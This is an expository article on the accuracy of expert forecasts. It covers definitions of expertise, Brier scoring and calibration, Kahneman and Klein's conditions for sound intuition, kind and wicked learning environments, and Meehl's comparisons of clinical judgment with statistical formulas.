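# When Domain Expertise Produces Accurate Forecasts

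## What counts as expertise, and what counts as an accurate forecast?

Domain expertise is the knowledge and skill that people gain from training or long work in one field, such as medicine, meteorology or finance. Governments, firms and patients rely on it to predict how a disease will progress, whether a borrower will repay, or whether a crisis will turn into a war. Since the 1950s, researchers in several disciplines have compared specialists' forecasts with what later happened, and the results differ a great deal from field to field. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015), a review of this work, reports that when meteorologists gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained about 90% of the time. Clinical psychologists and political pundits did only marginally better than novices at predicting psychological conditions and political events.

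Whether experts forecast well depends on the task and on what they are compared with. On the same task, a specialist can be more accurate than a beginner but less accurate than a one-line formula.

These comparisons involve four kinds of forecaster. A domain expert, or specialist, has advanced training or long professional experience in the subject of the forecast. A generalist forecaster is skilled at forecasting but has no special training in the subject; a "superforecaster" is someone researchers selected for past accuracy. A layperson has neither the training nor a forecasting record, though many studies use students or other novices as laypeople. A simple model, or formula, is an explicit rule that turns data into a forecast. It may be a weighted sum of a few measurements, a trend line, or the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a group of similar cases.

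### Who is an expert?

Researchers have used the word "expert" in at least three ways, and some of the apparent disagreement about experts comes from this.

In *The process-performance paradox in expert judgment*, Camerer and Johnson (1991) define an expert as "a person who is experienced at making predictions in a domain" (quoted in Hambrick's 1998 summary of the chapter) and who also has some professional or social credentials. This is one meaning of expertise, and it does not require the predictions to be accurate.

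Expertise can also mean a good reputation among peers. Kahneman and Klein (2009) write in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that researchers who study firefighters and similar professionals at work usually identify experts this way. For example, a captain counts as an expert if colleagues say that a fire would not have spread so far with that captain in charge. This method requires a consensus among colleagues and some evidence, even if unquantified, that the consensus reflects real success.

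Larrick and Feiler prefer the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson's stricter definition of expertise as domain-specific knowledge, gained through experience or training, that leads to "superior, reproducible performance". They require performance to be reproducible because luck affects almost every outcome, especially in small samples. They require performance at all because good reasoning is not enough. An astrologer can reason consistently about the stars and human behaviour and still make no correct predictions.

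How "expert" is defined determines what research on expert forecasts can find. If experts are by definition people who perform better, then "experts predict no better than laypeople" is a contradiction. The claim makes sense only if "expert" refers to training, experience or standing. Larrick and Feiler point out that the many studies in which reputed experts did no better than novices used the word in this social sense. The chapter *What leads experts astray?* (2015) also uses it this way. It covers estimates and predictions by people whose standing comes from qualifications, experience and status among peers, and leaves out practised skills such as surgery. This meaning is also more useful to anyone looking for a forecast, because a client can usually see a specialist's degree, job title and reputation but seldom a scored record of past predictions.

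### Knowing a subject and forecasting it

Camerer and Johnson subtitled their chapter "How can experts know so much and predict so badly?" Their abstract opens by imagining a fatal disease that has no cure, though an expensive drug keeps victims alive. Congress decides to give the drug to those whose lives it can extend longest. Only a few specialists can make that prediction, and they are busy searching for a cure and would rather avoid the new task. Both jobs draw on the same body of knowledge, but searching for a cure doesn't give the specialists practice at predicting how long the drug will extend a patient's life.

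The split is sharper in finance. Larrick and Feiler note that valuing a company's stock is a fairly predictable task. Analysts look at earnings, research spending, competition and market growth, and a simple rule (apply the market's current ratio of price to earnings) accounts for most of the valuation, so they tend to agree widely on the proper price. Predicting how the price will change is close to impossible, because in an efficient market the price already reflects what analysts know. Similarly, sports betting specialists can set a point spread (the expected margin of victory) that matches actual margins well over many games, but they cannot reliably pick the teams that will beat the spread.

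Real knowledge of a subject can help a person answer one question but not a closely related one. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm in the professions. Even weather forecasters, often cited as a success, predict routine temperature and precipitation better than hail. Knowing a subject well is therefore weak evidence that a person's forecast of a particular outcome will be accurate, unless, as Kahneman and Klein argue, the outcome is predictable from available signs and the person has had a proper chance to learn them.

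### Scoring a forecast

To compare forecasters at all, someone has to decide what counts as accurate. The usual measure for events that either happen or don't is the Brier score, named after a meteorologist at the U.S. Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was trying to solve a practical problem. Under many scoring schemes a forecaster could do better by gaming the scheme than by stating an honest opinion. He proposed squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and averaging over all forecasts:

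$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $y_i$ is its outcome. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, and 1 means complete certainty and error every time. (Brier's original version added up the squared gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as modern ones.)

Forecasters can't improve their expected score by misstating their beliefs. Suppose an event has a true chance $p$ and the forecaster says $x$. The expected score is $p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2$, which simplifies to $(x-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when $x = p$, so forecasters should state the probability they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper".

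A good Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster can have either one alone. As *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) points out, a model that predicts the base rate for every case has good calibration but no discrimination.

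The most common measure of discrimination is the AUC, or "area under the curve". *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) interprets it, for medical imaging, as the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen diseased patient as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

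An invented example with ten events, three of which happen, shows how these measures fit together. A layperson who knows nothing about the events gives each a 50% chance. Someone who knows only the base rate gives each 30%. An expert gives five events 80% and the other five 10%, and all three events that happen are among those given 80%. A formula gives the expert's top five 60% and the rest 5%.

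| Forecaster (invented) | Forecasts | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 50% for all ten | 0.250 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Base rate | 30% for all ten | 0.210 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Expert | 80% for five, 10% for five | 0.145 | 0.025 | 0.090 | 0.86 |
| Formula | 60% for five, 5% for five | 0.121 | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.86 |

The expert's score comes from three hits at 80% (a squared gap of 0.04 each), two false alarms at 80% (0.64 each) and five correct dismissals at 10% (0.01 each). These add up to 1.45, or 0.145 per event, and the two false alarms account for 1.28 of the total.

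To calculate the AUC, we pair each of the three events that happened with each of the seven that did not, which makes 21 pairs. In 15 pairs, the expert gave the higher probability to the event that happened. The other six are ties, which each count as half, so the AUC is 18 out of 21, or about 0.86. The formula gives the same figure because it sorts the events into the same two groups.

The two middle columns come from a decomposition that weather forecasters have used for decades. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) develops a version in which the mean score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Uncertainty is the score of the best constant forecast, here 0.21, and is the same for everyone answering the same questions. Discrimination is how much the forecaster's sorting of events would improve on that score if the stated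 probabilities were replaced with the observed frequencies. In the example, those frequencies are 60% for the five likely events and 0% for the rest, which would score 0.12. Miscalibration is how much the forecaster loses by stating probabilities that differ from those frequencies.

Since expert and formula have the same discrimination, the whole gap between them, about 0.024, is calibration. The expert ranked the events as well as the formula did but was too confident. Counting only right and wrong calls would hide this, because with a cut-off at 50% both make two mistakes in ten. Reporting only the AUC would hide it too. The distinction matters in practice because overconfidence is often easier to correct than ignorance. Anyone with a long enough record of the expert's forecasts could learn to read "80%" as "60%", but no relabelling could help the person who says 30% every time.

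Real experts can show the same mixture. Larrick and Feiler describe a study in which information-technology specialists and undergraduates estimated facts such as the share of Americans who banked online in January 2001. The specialists' estimates were more accurate. But when the researchers asked both groups for ranges that would contain the true figure 90% of the time, the specialists gave narrower ranges, and each group's ranges contained the true figure less than half the time.

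Whether calibration or discrimination matters more can depend on the scoring rule. Dimitriadis and colleagues analysed day-ahead forecasts of solar flares for 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts were well calibrated but discriminated poorly, while Trinity College Dublin's discriminated better but were badly calibrated. The Korean forecasts had the better Brier score, 0.184 against 0.193. The ranking reverses under the logarithmic score, another proper rule, which penalises forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The Korean score is infinite under this rule because the agency gave zero probability to at least one outcome that occurred.

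Raw Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, because some sets are easier. In a place where it rains on 2% of days, a person who says 2% every morning scores about 0.02 without showing any skill. Scores from small samples are also unreliable. If just one more of the expert's five likely events had happened in the invented example, the expert would have beaten the formula, scoring 0.085 to its 0.101.

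All this assumes the forecaster gave a number. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists, lists different checks for a rainfall amount, a probability of rain and a worded outlook, and its methods for worded outlooks don't include probability scores. Much expert opinion about politics or technology comes in words such as "likely" or "a serious risk", which nobody can score without first guessing what number the speaker had in mind.

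### Better than whom?

Specialists' forecasts can be compared with those of laypeople, generalist forecasters or simple models, and each comparison tests something different. Beating laypeople shows that training or experience in the subject helps. Beating generalist forecasters also shows that subject knowledge adds something beyond general care with evidence and probabilities. Beating a simple model shows that the specialist's judgment gets more out of the available information than a fixed rule does. A specialist can pass one of these tests and fail another.

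Kahneman and Klein trace a long disagreement in psychology partly to different standards for judging professionals. Klein belongs to naturalistic decision making, a tradition whose researchers admire skilled professionals and compare them with their peers. They treat the best practitioners as the standard and study what separates them from mediocre colleagues and novices. Kahneman comes from the research on heuristics and biases, where researchers are more sceptical and prefer to compare the professional with a model that makes the best possible use of the same information. If a weighted sum of a few variables predicts new cases better than the professional does, the professional's performance is suboptimal, however impressive it looks to colleagues. The comparison has to use new cases because a formula fitted to old cases will always look good on them.

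The sceptics' standard is much more demanding, and the two authors agree that experienced clinicians may well predict better than novices but worse than a linear model. Camerer and Johnson reviewed research that found this pattern. In Hambrick's summary, professionals and graduate students beat novices at some kinds of clinical assessment, the professionals did no better than the graduate students, and statistical models were quite often more accurate than the experts. Whether these results show that expertise works therefore depends on whether clinicians are compared with novices or with statistical models.

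Comparing experts only with one another can hide their skill entirely. Larrick and Feiler give the example of the American football draft, in which professional teams take turns choosing college players. Any team's scouts can forecast talent better than a group of novices, and players chosen earlier tend to have better careers. But all the teams have invested heavily in the same ability, so none is reliably better than the others, and a study that compared only teams would find only chance differences in accuracy.

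Comparing experts only with novices doesn't show whether the experts forecast well, because both groups may be bad. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices about the decisions that adversaries would make in eight real conflicts. The experts, using unaided judgment, were little better than the novices, and neither group was much better than guessing. Even if the experts had clearly beaten the novices, a reader would still have needed the accuracy of guessing to judge whether the experts' forecasts were useful.

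## When does experience produce sound intuition?

Experience did little for the experts who forecast those eight conflicts. In other jobs it makes an obvious difference, much of it through intuition, meaning judgments that come to mind on their own, before the person can say what they rest on. In the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's account, a cue in the situation brings back a pattern that the expert has stored from earlier cases, along with an answer. Despite their differences, Kahneman and Klein both accept Simon's conclusion that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A small child does the same thing when she recognizes a dog but can't list the features that gave it away.

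On this account, a good hunch about what will happen next is a memory of what happened in similar cases.

### From a cue to an answer

The idea grew out of research on chess. Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud while they chose a move in a realistic position. According to Larrick and Feiler, he found that the masters' advantage came from quickly thinking of a few very good moves, not from calculating faster or further ahead. Novices considered more moves with less idea of which were promising. Simon and William Chase then let masters and novices look briefly at a board and asked them to recall it. The masters recalled it more accurately when the position could have come from a real game, but not when the pieces were placed at random, so they did not simply have better memories. They had a store of familiar positions, which Chase and Simon estimated at 50,000 to 100,000. Building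 it takes a strong player about a decade of serious play.

Klein found something similar among the commanders of firefighting companies, who have no time to draw up a list of options. A commander usually thought of one plan, rather than comparing two as Klein and his colleagues had expected. The commander imagined how the plan would play out in the fire at hand, adjusted it if it had a flaw, and turned to the next most plausible plan only if the flaw couldn't be fixed. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making. It involves a good deal of forecasting, since the commander has to anticipate how flames will spread and notice signs that a house is about to collapse.

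The best-known medical example comes from neonatal intensive care. Nurses in one unit could identify infants who were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. When Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) asked how they did it, the nurses couldn't at first explain. The researchers then asked about specific incidents in structured interviews, a method Kahneman and Klein describe, and identified a range of cues the nurses were using. Some of these had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so the nurses were very unlikely to have learned them in general medical training. A follow-up study confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and led to a training programme for new staff.

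Interviews about particular incidents are useful for finding cues, but they don't show how many healthy babies also worried a nurse. Larrick and Feiler describe a study of skin disease that tests accuracy more directly. Kulatunga-Moruzi and colleagues (2004) showed doctors a photograph of a skin complaint, a written list of every sign in the photograph, or the list followed by the photograph. All the listed signs were present, but only some mattered for the diagnosis. Trainee doctors did better when they read the list before seeing the photograph. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list than when they looked at the photograph in their usual way. Practice had apparently taught them where to look, and the complete list interfered with that.

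### Two conditions

If intuition is recognition, it can fail because the cues have little to do with the outcome, or because the person never learned which cues matter. Kahneman and Klein therefore set two conditions for skilled intuition. First, the environment must be valid enough, meaning that cues available at the time have a stable relationship with what happens later. Second, the person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback. The person doesn't need to be able to name the cues; the nurses couldn't name theirs.

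There are very probably early signs that a burning building will collapse or that an infant has an infection. A share price gives no such sign of where it will go next, because it already reflects what traders know. So Kahneman and Klein would trust a fire commander's hunch that a floor will collapse over a trader's hunch that a stock will rise, even if both had equally long careers and felt equally sure.

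People can lack the opportunity to learn even in a high-validity environment. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a firefighting crew in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. Steel weakens in a fire as predictably there as anywhere else, but the crew has never encountered the situation and has no pattern for it.

A valid environment can also be very uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker and bridge as high-validity environments because skilled players learn to recognise favourable bets, even though the better player often loses a hand. Chance still slows the learning. Suppose a bet at even odds wins 55% of the time. Over $n$ bets, the observed win rate has a standard error (its typical distance from the true rate) of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. After 25 bets that is 10 percentage points, twice the bet's five-point edge over a coin toss. It takes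 about 400 bets for the edge to equal two standard errors and stand out clearly from chance. A card player can play 400 hands in a few long sessions, but someone who makes one such judgment a year would need 400 years.

The amount of practice needed depends on the skill. Larrick and Feiler cite a figure of about ten years or 10,000 hours from the expertise literature, but add that some players have become chess grandmasters after only 3,000. They also point out that researchers got the figure by finding people who had become experts and counting their hours. Those people were probably gifted to begin with, so the figure may not hold for the average learner. Repeating easy work also stops helping after a while. A doctor who sees only elementary cases for a decade stops improving, and improves again only with harder, unfamiliar cases.

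### Why confidence is a poor guide

Even when people lack the skill to answer a question, an answer often comes to mind. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a student about to graduate, who read fluently at the age of four. Asked to guess her grade average, most people immediately think of one about as impressive as her early reading. They have replaced the hard question of how she will do at university with the easy one of how remarkable her reading was.

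A sound prediction of Julie's university grades from her early reading allows for the weak link between the two. Suppose the correlation is 0.3, an invented figure, and her reading was two standard deviations above average, at about the 98th percentile. The best guess for her grades is then $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$ standard deviations above average, or about the 73rd percentile, whereas the intuitive answer is close to the 98th.

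An unskilled intuitive answer feels the same as a skilled one. Kahneman learned this as a young man in the Israel Defense Forces, where he assessed candidates for officer training from field tests and an interview. He felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could tell how well that person would do. Results from the training school later showed that the assessments had negligible validity, but the feeling persisted with the next candidates. He later called this the illusion of validity.

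People's confidence in a judgment depends more on how coherent the evidence is than on how good it is. Kahneman told the consulting firm McKinsey that people who can construct a simple, coherent story will feel confident however poorly it is grounded in reality. Several pieces of evidence that repeat the same weak point can therefore make a forecaster more confident but no more accurate. Luck can also raise confidence without better judgment. Kahneman and Klein both told McKinsey that executives who reach the top are good at making others confident in their judgment, and Kahneman added that a few lucky risks can be enough to earn a reputation for good judgment.

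Kahneman and Klein observe that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically refuse to judge matters outside their competence, and refer clients to someone who knows the local conditions or the material better. They attribute this to standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. An expert's readiness to say "that isn't my area" may therefore be a useful sign of how reliable their other answers are, but confidence alone is not.

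### Where researchers have found skill

The psychologist James Shanteau had looked for the same boundary 17 years earlier by comparing professions. At the time, decision researchers reported that experts made flawed and biased judgments, while cognitive scientists reported that experts were highly competent and differed from novices in nearly every way. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, suggested that both were right about the experts they had studied. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied people in static fields, such as physicists. In his theory, an expert's competence depends on knowledge of the field, psychological traits, cognitive skills and decision strategies, and also on whether the task has suitable characteristics.

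As Kahneman and Klein summarise the review, there was evidence of real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. Experienced people did poorly as stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Shanteau then set out the task features that separated good performance from poor:

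| Feature of the task | Where experts did well | Where experts did poorly |
|---|---|---|
| What the expert examines | Stays the same | Changes |
| Subject of the decision | Things | Behaviour |
| Experts' view of what they are examining | They agree | They disagree |
| Predictability | Higher | Lower |
| Errors | People expect some | People expect few |
| Repetition | The task recurs | Each case is unique |
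| Feedback | Available | Unavailable |
| Analysis | Objective methods exist | Subjective only |
| Structure | The problem splits into parts | It does not |
| Decision aids | Common | Rare |

The row on errors may seem backwards. A plausible explanation is that people who accept some error as normal can examine their mistakes and learn from them, while people who are expected never to be wrong have reason to explain their mistakes away.

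The table is a useful description, but it doesn't establish which features matter. It has ten features and only 21 professions, and the features tend to occur together. Recurring tasks usually provide feedback, for example, and recurrence and feedback both make it easier to build a decision aid. Some features, such as static material, can't be essential, because fire commanders and weather forecasters learn to predict things that change by the minute. Kahneman and Klein keep predictability, the amount of experience and the quality of feedback as the main factors, and mention static material only as an extra feature on Shanteau's list.

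The two lists also tend to differ in how much prediction the work requires. Livestock judges, grain inspectors and photo interpreters mostly assess something in front of them, while admissions officers, personnel selectors and stockbrokers have to predict what a person or a market will do. Some of the gap in performance may therefore arise because predicting the future is harder than judging the present. But astronomers and insurance analysts also make predictions, and they are on the list of experts who perform well.

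### Skill at some tasks and not at others

Nurses, physicians and auditors are on both lists because their expertise is fractionated. Kahneman and Klein's example is that auditors who are good with "hard" data, such as the money that customers owe a firm, may do much less well with "soft" data, such as indications of fraud. The evidence is only a personal communication from Shanteau, but the two conditions suggest why it could be true. Auditors can check an unpaid invoice against later payments, but an auditor who misses a fraud may never find out, because fraudsters hide what they do.

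Weather forecasters may predict hail less accurately than rain partly because they see it less often. In a town with rain on 100 days a year and hail on two, a forecaster would see 1,000 days of rain and 20 of hail in ten years. With the same training and instruments, the forecaster would have had fifty times as many chances to learn what comes before rain as what comes before hail.

Klein and Kahneman worry about different ways that experts can miss the limits of their skill. Klein thinks of a person who does one job all the time and occasionally meets an unusual case, and he regards the ability to notice such cases as part of real expertise. Kahneman thinks of professionals who take knowledge that serves them well for one purpose and use it for another. A psychotherapist may read a patient's mood very well from minute to minute, and be right often enough to feel like a good judge of that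 patient, but may have no skill in predicting how the patient will be in five years. The therapist gets no warning in the consulting room that the long-term prediction is a different task.

### Kind and wicked environments

In a 2001 book, the psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment kind if feedback is accurate and plentiful and connects outcomes with the judgments that led to them, and wicked if feedback is poor, misleading or missing. His example of someone in a kind environment is a meteorologist, who knows how weather systems develop and has plenty of current information to base a forecast on (repeated in Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, 2015).

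Robin Hogarth illustrated a wicked environment with a story from the medical author Lewis Thomas. A physician in an early 20th-century New York hospital had a reputation for spotting typhoid fever before anyone else. He thought the look of the tongue was highly diagnostic, so he went round the ward feeling patients' tongues and predicting who would fall ill. His predictions were always correct, but only because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was giving them typhoid. The outcomes he saw reinforced his mistaken belief that he could detect the disease early.

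*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) defines the distinction more exactly by how well the cases a person learns from match the cases the person must later judge. In its example, a personnel manager uses a test score to predict how job candidates will perform. Ideally, the test would predict performance perfectly, and new candidates would be just like earlier ones. In practice, chance affects how people perform, so the match is only approximate. Hogarth and colleagues call both situations kind.

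An environment is wicked when past and present differ for a systematic reason, and in the hiring example this can happen in several ways:

- The firm never hired anyone with a low score, so the manager has no idea how low scorers would have done.
- The local university has lowered its admission standards, and top candidates no longer apply, but the manager doesn't know this.
- The firm gave its recruits excellent mentors, which raised their performance, and the manager credits the test.
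- The manager has been going by something unrelated to the job, such as physical appearance.

Random mismatches matter less as cases accumulate, but systematic ones may remain just as important. For example, a manager with thirty years of records on hired candidates knows no more about the rejected candidates than a manager with three years of records.

A kind environment can still be unpredictable. Hogarth and colleagues say that with enough noise, forecasts in a kind environment can be less accurate than forecasts in some wicked ones. Stock picking comes close to this. Traders find out quickly and unambiguously whether a share has risen, and they can also see the prices of shares they didn't buy. They still don't learn to predict prices, because the information available to them has almost no predictive value. This is why Kahneman and Klein require both of their conditions.

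### How feedback fails

Delayed feedback does the most harm to long-range forecasts. Kahneman and Klein say that finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts get ample feedback on some of their tasks, typically short-term ones, but that feedback on their long-term judgments is late, sparse and ambiguous. They often learn that their short-term forecasts were right, and can easily carry that confidence over to their long-term ones.

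Forecasters can keep a mistaken belief when outcomes are ambiguous, even if they learn the outcomes promptly. An analyst who says that a government is "under serious pressure" can count almost any later event as confirmation. A therapist whose patient recovers can't tell whether the cause was the therapy, a new job, or the passing of time.

Selected outcomes are harder to notice, because the cases the forecaster does see are clear. Suppose a firm has 100 applicants, of whom 70 would do well in the job. The manager interviews them all and hires 50, but the interviews are worthless, so the choice is effectively random. About 35 of the 50 recruits do well, and the manager concludes from this 70% success rate that the interviews work. The 50 rejected applicants would have succeeded at about the same rate, but the manager never sees this because they work elsewhere. If good mentoring then raises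 the recruits' success rate to 80%, the manager will seem even better at hiring.

Selection can also happen before a person starts to learn. Hogarth and colleagues mention that fund companies drop poorly performing mutual funds, so an investor who studies the survivors will overestimate past returns. Journalists have the same problem when they study only successful businesses to learn why businesses succeed. People also select their own evidence when they avoid whatever hurt them last time. A manager who abandons a new process after a bad first month will never learn whether the second month would have been better.

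Some forecasts change the outcome. The typhoid doctor's predictions were self-fulfilling, but a prediction can also prevent what it predicts. If a nurse raises the alarm about an infection and the infant gets antibiotics in time, only a mild illness follows, and nobody can tell from the outcome alone whether the alarm saved a life or was false. A fire commander's warning has less of this problem, because a house that is about to fall still falls after the commander pulls the crew out, and everyone on the street can see it.

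### Predicting rain and diagnosing pneumonia

Weather forecasters get close to the best feedback of any profession. The U.S. National Weather Service began routinely issuing probability forecasts for precipitation nationwide in 1965. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) reported on operational and experimental programmes in the United States and concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for precipitation and for maximum and minimum temperatures. "Reliable" is the meteorologist's word for well calibrated. Reliability doesn't measure how well the forecasters separated wet days from dry ones.

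Now take a doctor who has to put a number on the chance that a coughing patient has pneumonia. The disease certainly has valid cues, such as fever and the sounds in the chest. The forecaster's advantage is almost entirely in the chance to learn:

- It either rains at the gauge or it doesn't, after a high forecast and a low one alike. A doctor usually sends only the more worrying patients for an X-ray, and may never learn what was wrong with the rest.
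- The rain arrives within a day or so and takes no notice of the forecast. The patient may recover in a fortnight because of the treatment, or would have recovered anyway.
- The forecaster states a probability every day, and an office can compare a year of them with the record. Doctors rarely write down a number, so there is nothing to compare.
- Missing a case of pneumonia is much worse than ordering an unneeded X-ray. That is a good reason to order the X-ray, and it may also tempt the doctor to call the disease likelier than it is.

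If Kahneman and Klein are right, we should expect the forecaster's estimates to be better calibrated than the doctor's, even if the doctor is just as intelligent and has trained for longer.

However, the forecasters rely on more than intuition. Their offices give them predictions from numerical and statistical models, which they look at before making their own forecasts. The forecasters' good calibration is evidence that people can learn to estimate probabilities well when they have prompt feedback and good tools, but it is weaker evidence of what people could do by recognition alone.

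### Is the theory circular?

The claim that experts do well in valid environments can't be tested if the only way to judge an environment's validity is by how well its experts do. Kahneman and Klein come close to this circular reasoning when they discuss the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts made no better long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. They infer from the consistency of the failure that the environment must be at fault. But the same result could have other explanations, such as experts lacking the feedback they needed to learn cues that did exist.

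One reply is to measure validity without the experts. Let $V$ be the best accuracy anyone could reach with the information available at the time of the forecast. $V$ must be at least as high as the accuracy a formula reaches on new cases. So when a formula predicts well and experts with the same information predict badly, the environment is valid, and the problem lies with the experts or with what they had the chance to learn. But when both do badly, there may still be cues that neither has used. For example, a formula built from the textbooks of the time would have missed some of the signs the neonatal nurses were using.

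Low validity is therefore hard to prove from failures alone, so it helps to have a separate reason to expect it. For share prices, market efficiency is a good reason. For long-term politics, Kahneman and Klein offer a thought experiment. Had the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao been female, the 20th century would surely have gone very differently, and nobody could have predicted how. This is a reason to doubt forecasts that reach several decades ahead, but a much weaker reason to doubt a forecast about next year's election, where most of the people and parties are already known.

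Kahneman and Klein make the testable claim that people will find simple, valid cues if they get enough experience and rapid feedback, except where the feedback misleads them. Evidence against this claim would be a formula that used a strong, simple cue that experienced professionals with good feedback had overlooked. According to Kahneman and Klein, research comparing clinicians with formulas, which began with the psychologist Paul Meehl, has produced no such case.

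Their own article contains an awkward example. Baseball scouts and managers, they write, had ample opportunity to acquire skill, yet many were insensitive to important variables and paid too much attention to a player's looks. This may well be because scouts mostly see how a player turns out only if a team signs him, and then only years later, which would make their environment wicked. But almost any profession's feedback has some flaw if one looks for it after the experts have failed, so the second condition has its own version of the circularity problem. Assessing the feedback before the accuracy avoids this.

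In a 2011 experiment, Hogarth and Soyer controlled the feedback themselves. They took probability problems that people usually get wrong and let participants watch simulated outcomes one after another before answering. Hogarth and colleagues report that the participants' answers were then quite accurate. Because the experimenters set the feedback, they didn't have to infer the quality of the environment from the quality of the judgments. However, the problems were well-defined random processes, very different from what a scout or a diplomat faces over a career.

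Kahneman and Klein say sound intuition requires "adequately valid" cues and an adequate opportunity to learn them, but their theory sets no threshold for either, and they disagree about what is adequate. Klein told McKinsey that major business decisions, such as entering a market or buying a company, don't take place in high-validity environments but have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. Kahneman said he would be wary of intuition about anything unique or nearly so. They agree that experience can produce sound intuition about fires and not about stocks, but many of the questions people want experts to forecast fall in between.

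### Forecasts that don't rely on intuition

Kahneman and Klein asked when a professional's intuitions deserve trust. Their conditions don't apply unchanged to forecasts that an expert reaches by deliberate analysis. An astronomer, for example, can calculate when an eclipse will happen without ever having seen one. Larrick and Feiler cite research in which kidney specialists drew on basic science more than medical students did when faced with a complex set of symptoms. Klein's fire commanders used both intuition and analysis, since a plan came to mind through recognition and they then thought through what it would do.

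A specialist may forecast a one-off event well without having practised on many similar ones. This helps explain some of Shanteau's features. If a problem can be split into parts, an expert can apply tested knowledge to each part, even if the combination is new. An objective method of analysis gives the expert something to rely on besides memory.

Analysis still depends on feedback, but other people can supply it. Astronomers trust their calculations because generations of astronomers have checked such predictions against the sky. An analyst may reason just as deliberately from a model of a country's politics, but has much less reason to trust the result if the model has never been tested this way. Unlike recognition, deliberate reasoning can also fail when each step looks sensible, because the analyst left out something important, such as what a competitor was about to do.

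## Do experts beat simple formulas that use the same information?

Experts who forecast by intuition and those who reason step by step usually both finish by weighing the evidence in their heads. Psychologists call this clinical prediction, whatever the expert's profession. In mechanical prediction, also called actuarial prediction, a fixed rule turns the evidence into a forecast, so the same evidence always produces the same forecast. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl asked which method is more accurate. He did not start from a low opinion of clinicians, and wrote in a paper soon afterwards that reflecting on his own thinking as a psychotherapist had helped persuade him that clinicians have certain unique abilities.

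### What Meehl compared

Meehl separated the kind of information a forecaster has from the way the forecaster combines it, and his question was only about the combining. A psychologist can interpret a set of test scores informally or put them into an equation. A nurse's note that a patient seems "withdrawn" can shape a doctor's hunch, or a clerk can record it as a 1 and add it to a total.

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe the earliest study they know of, published in 1928 by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. He studied 3,000 people on parole from three Illinois prisons. For each person, he took 21 facts, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable or unfavourable according to experts. Three prison psychiatrists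 also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizeable share of cases undecided, whereas the count gave a prediction for everyone.

In 1943, Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from a student's aptitude test score and high school record. The counsellors had both figures, along with notes from a preliminary interview, personality and vocational interest scores, and an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies. They also interviewed each student themselves. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, but were significantly worse at predicting men's.

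The largest gap was in a 1941 study by Wittman, who predicted how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Her scale had 30 items, which she weighted by judgment based on earlier research. Of the patients who went into remission, the scale predicted 90% correctly and the psychiatric staff 52%. Across all 343 patients, the figures work out to about 81% and 45%. Many of the items were impressions of the kind psychiatrists form every day, including whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character in the Freudian sense, so the scale did better with the same sort of information.

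By 1954, researchers had published about 20 such comparisons. Grove and Meehl say that the statistical method did as well as or better than informal judgment in every one. (Meehl had originally credited one study to the clinicians, but its statistics contained an error, and they now count it as a tie.)

### The later reviews

The book prompted many more studies. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, reviewed those on human health and behaviour and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

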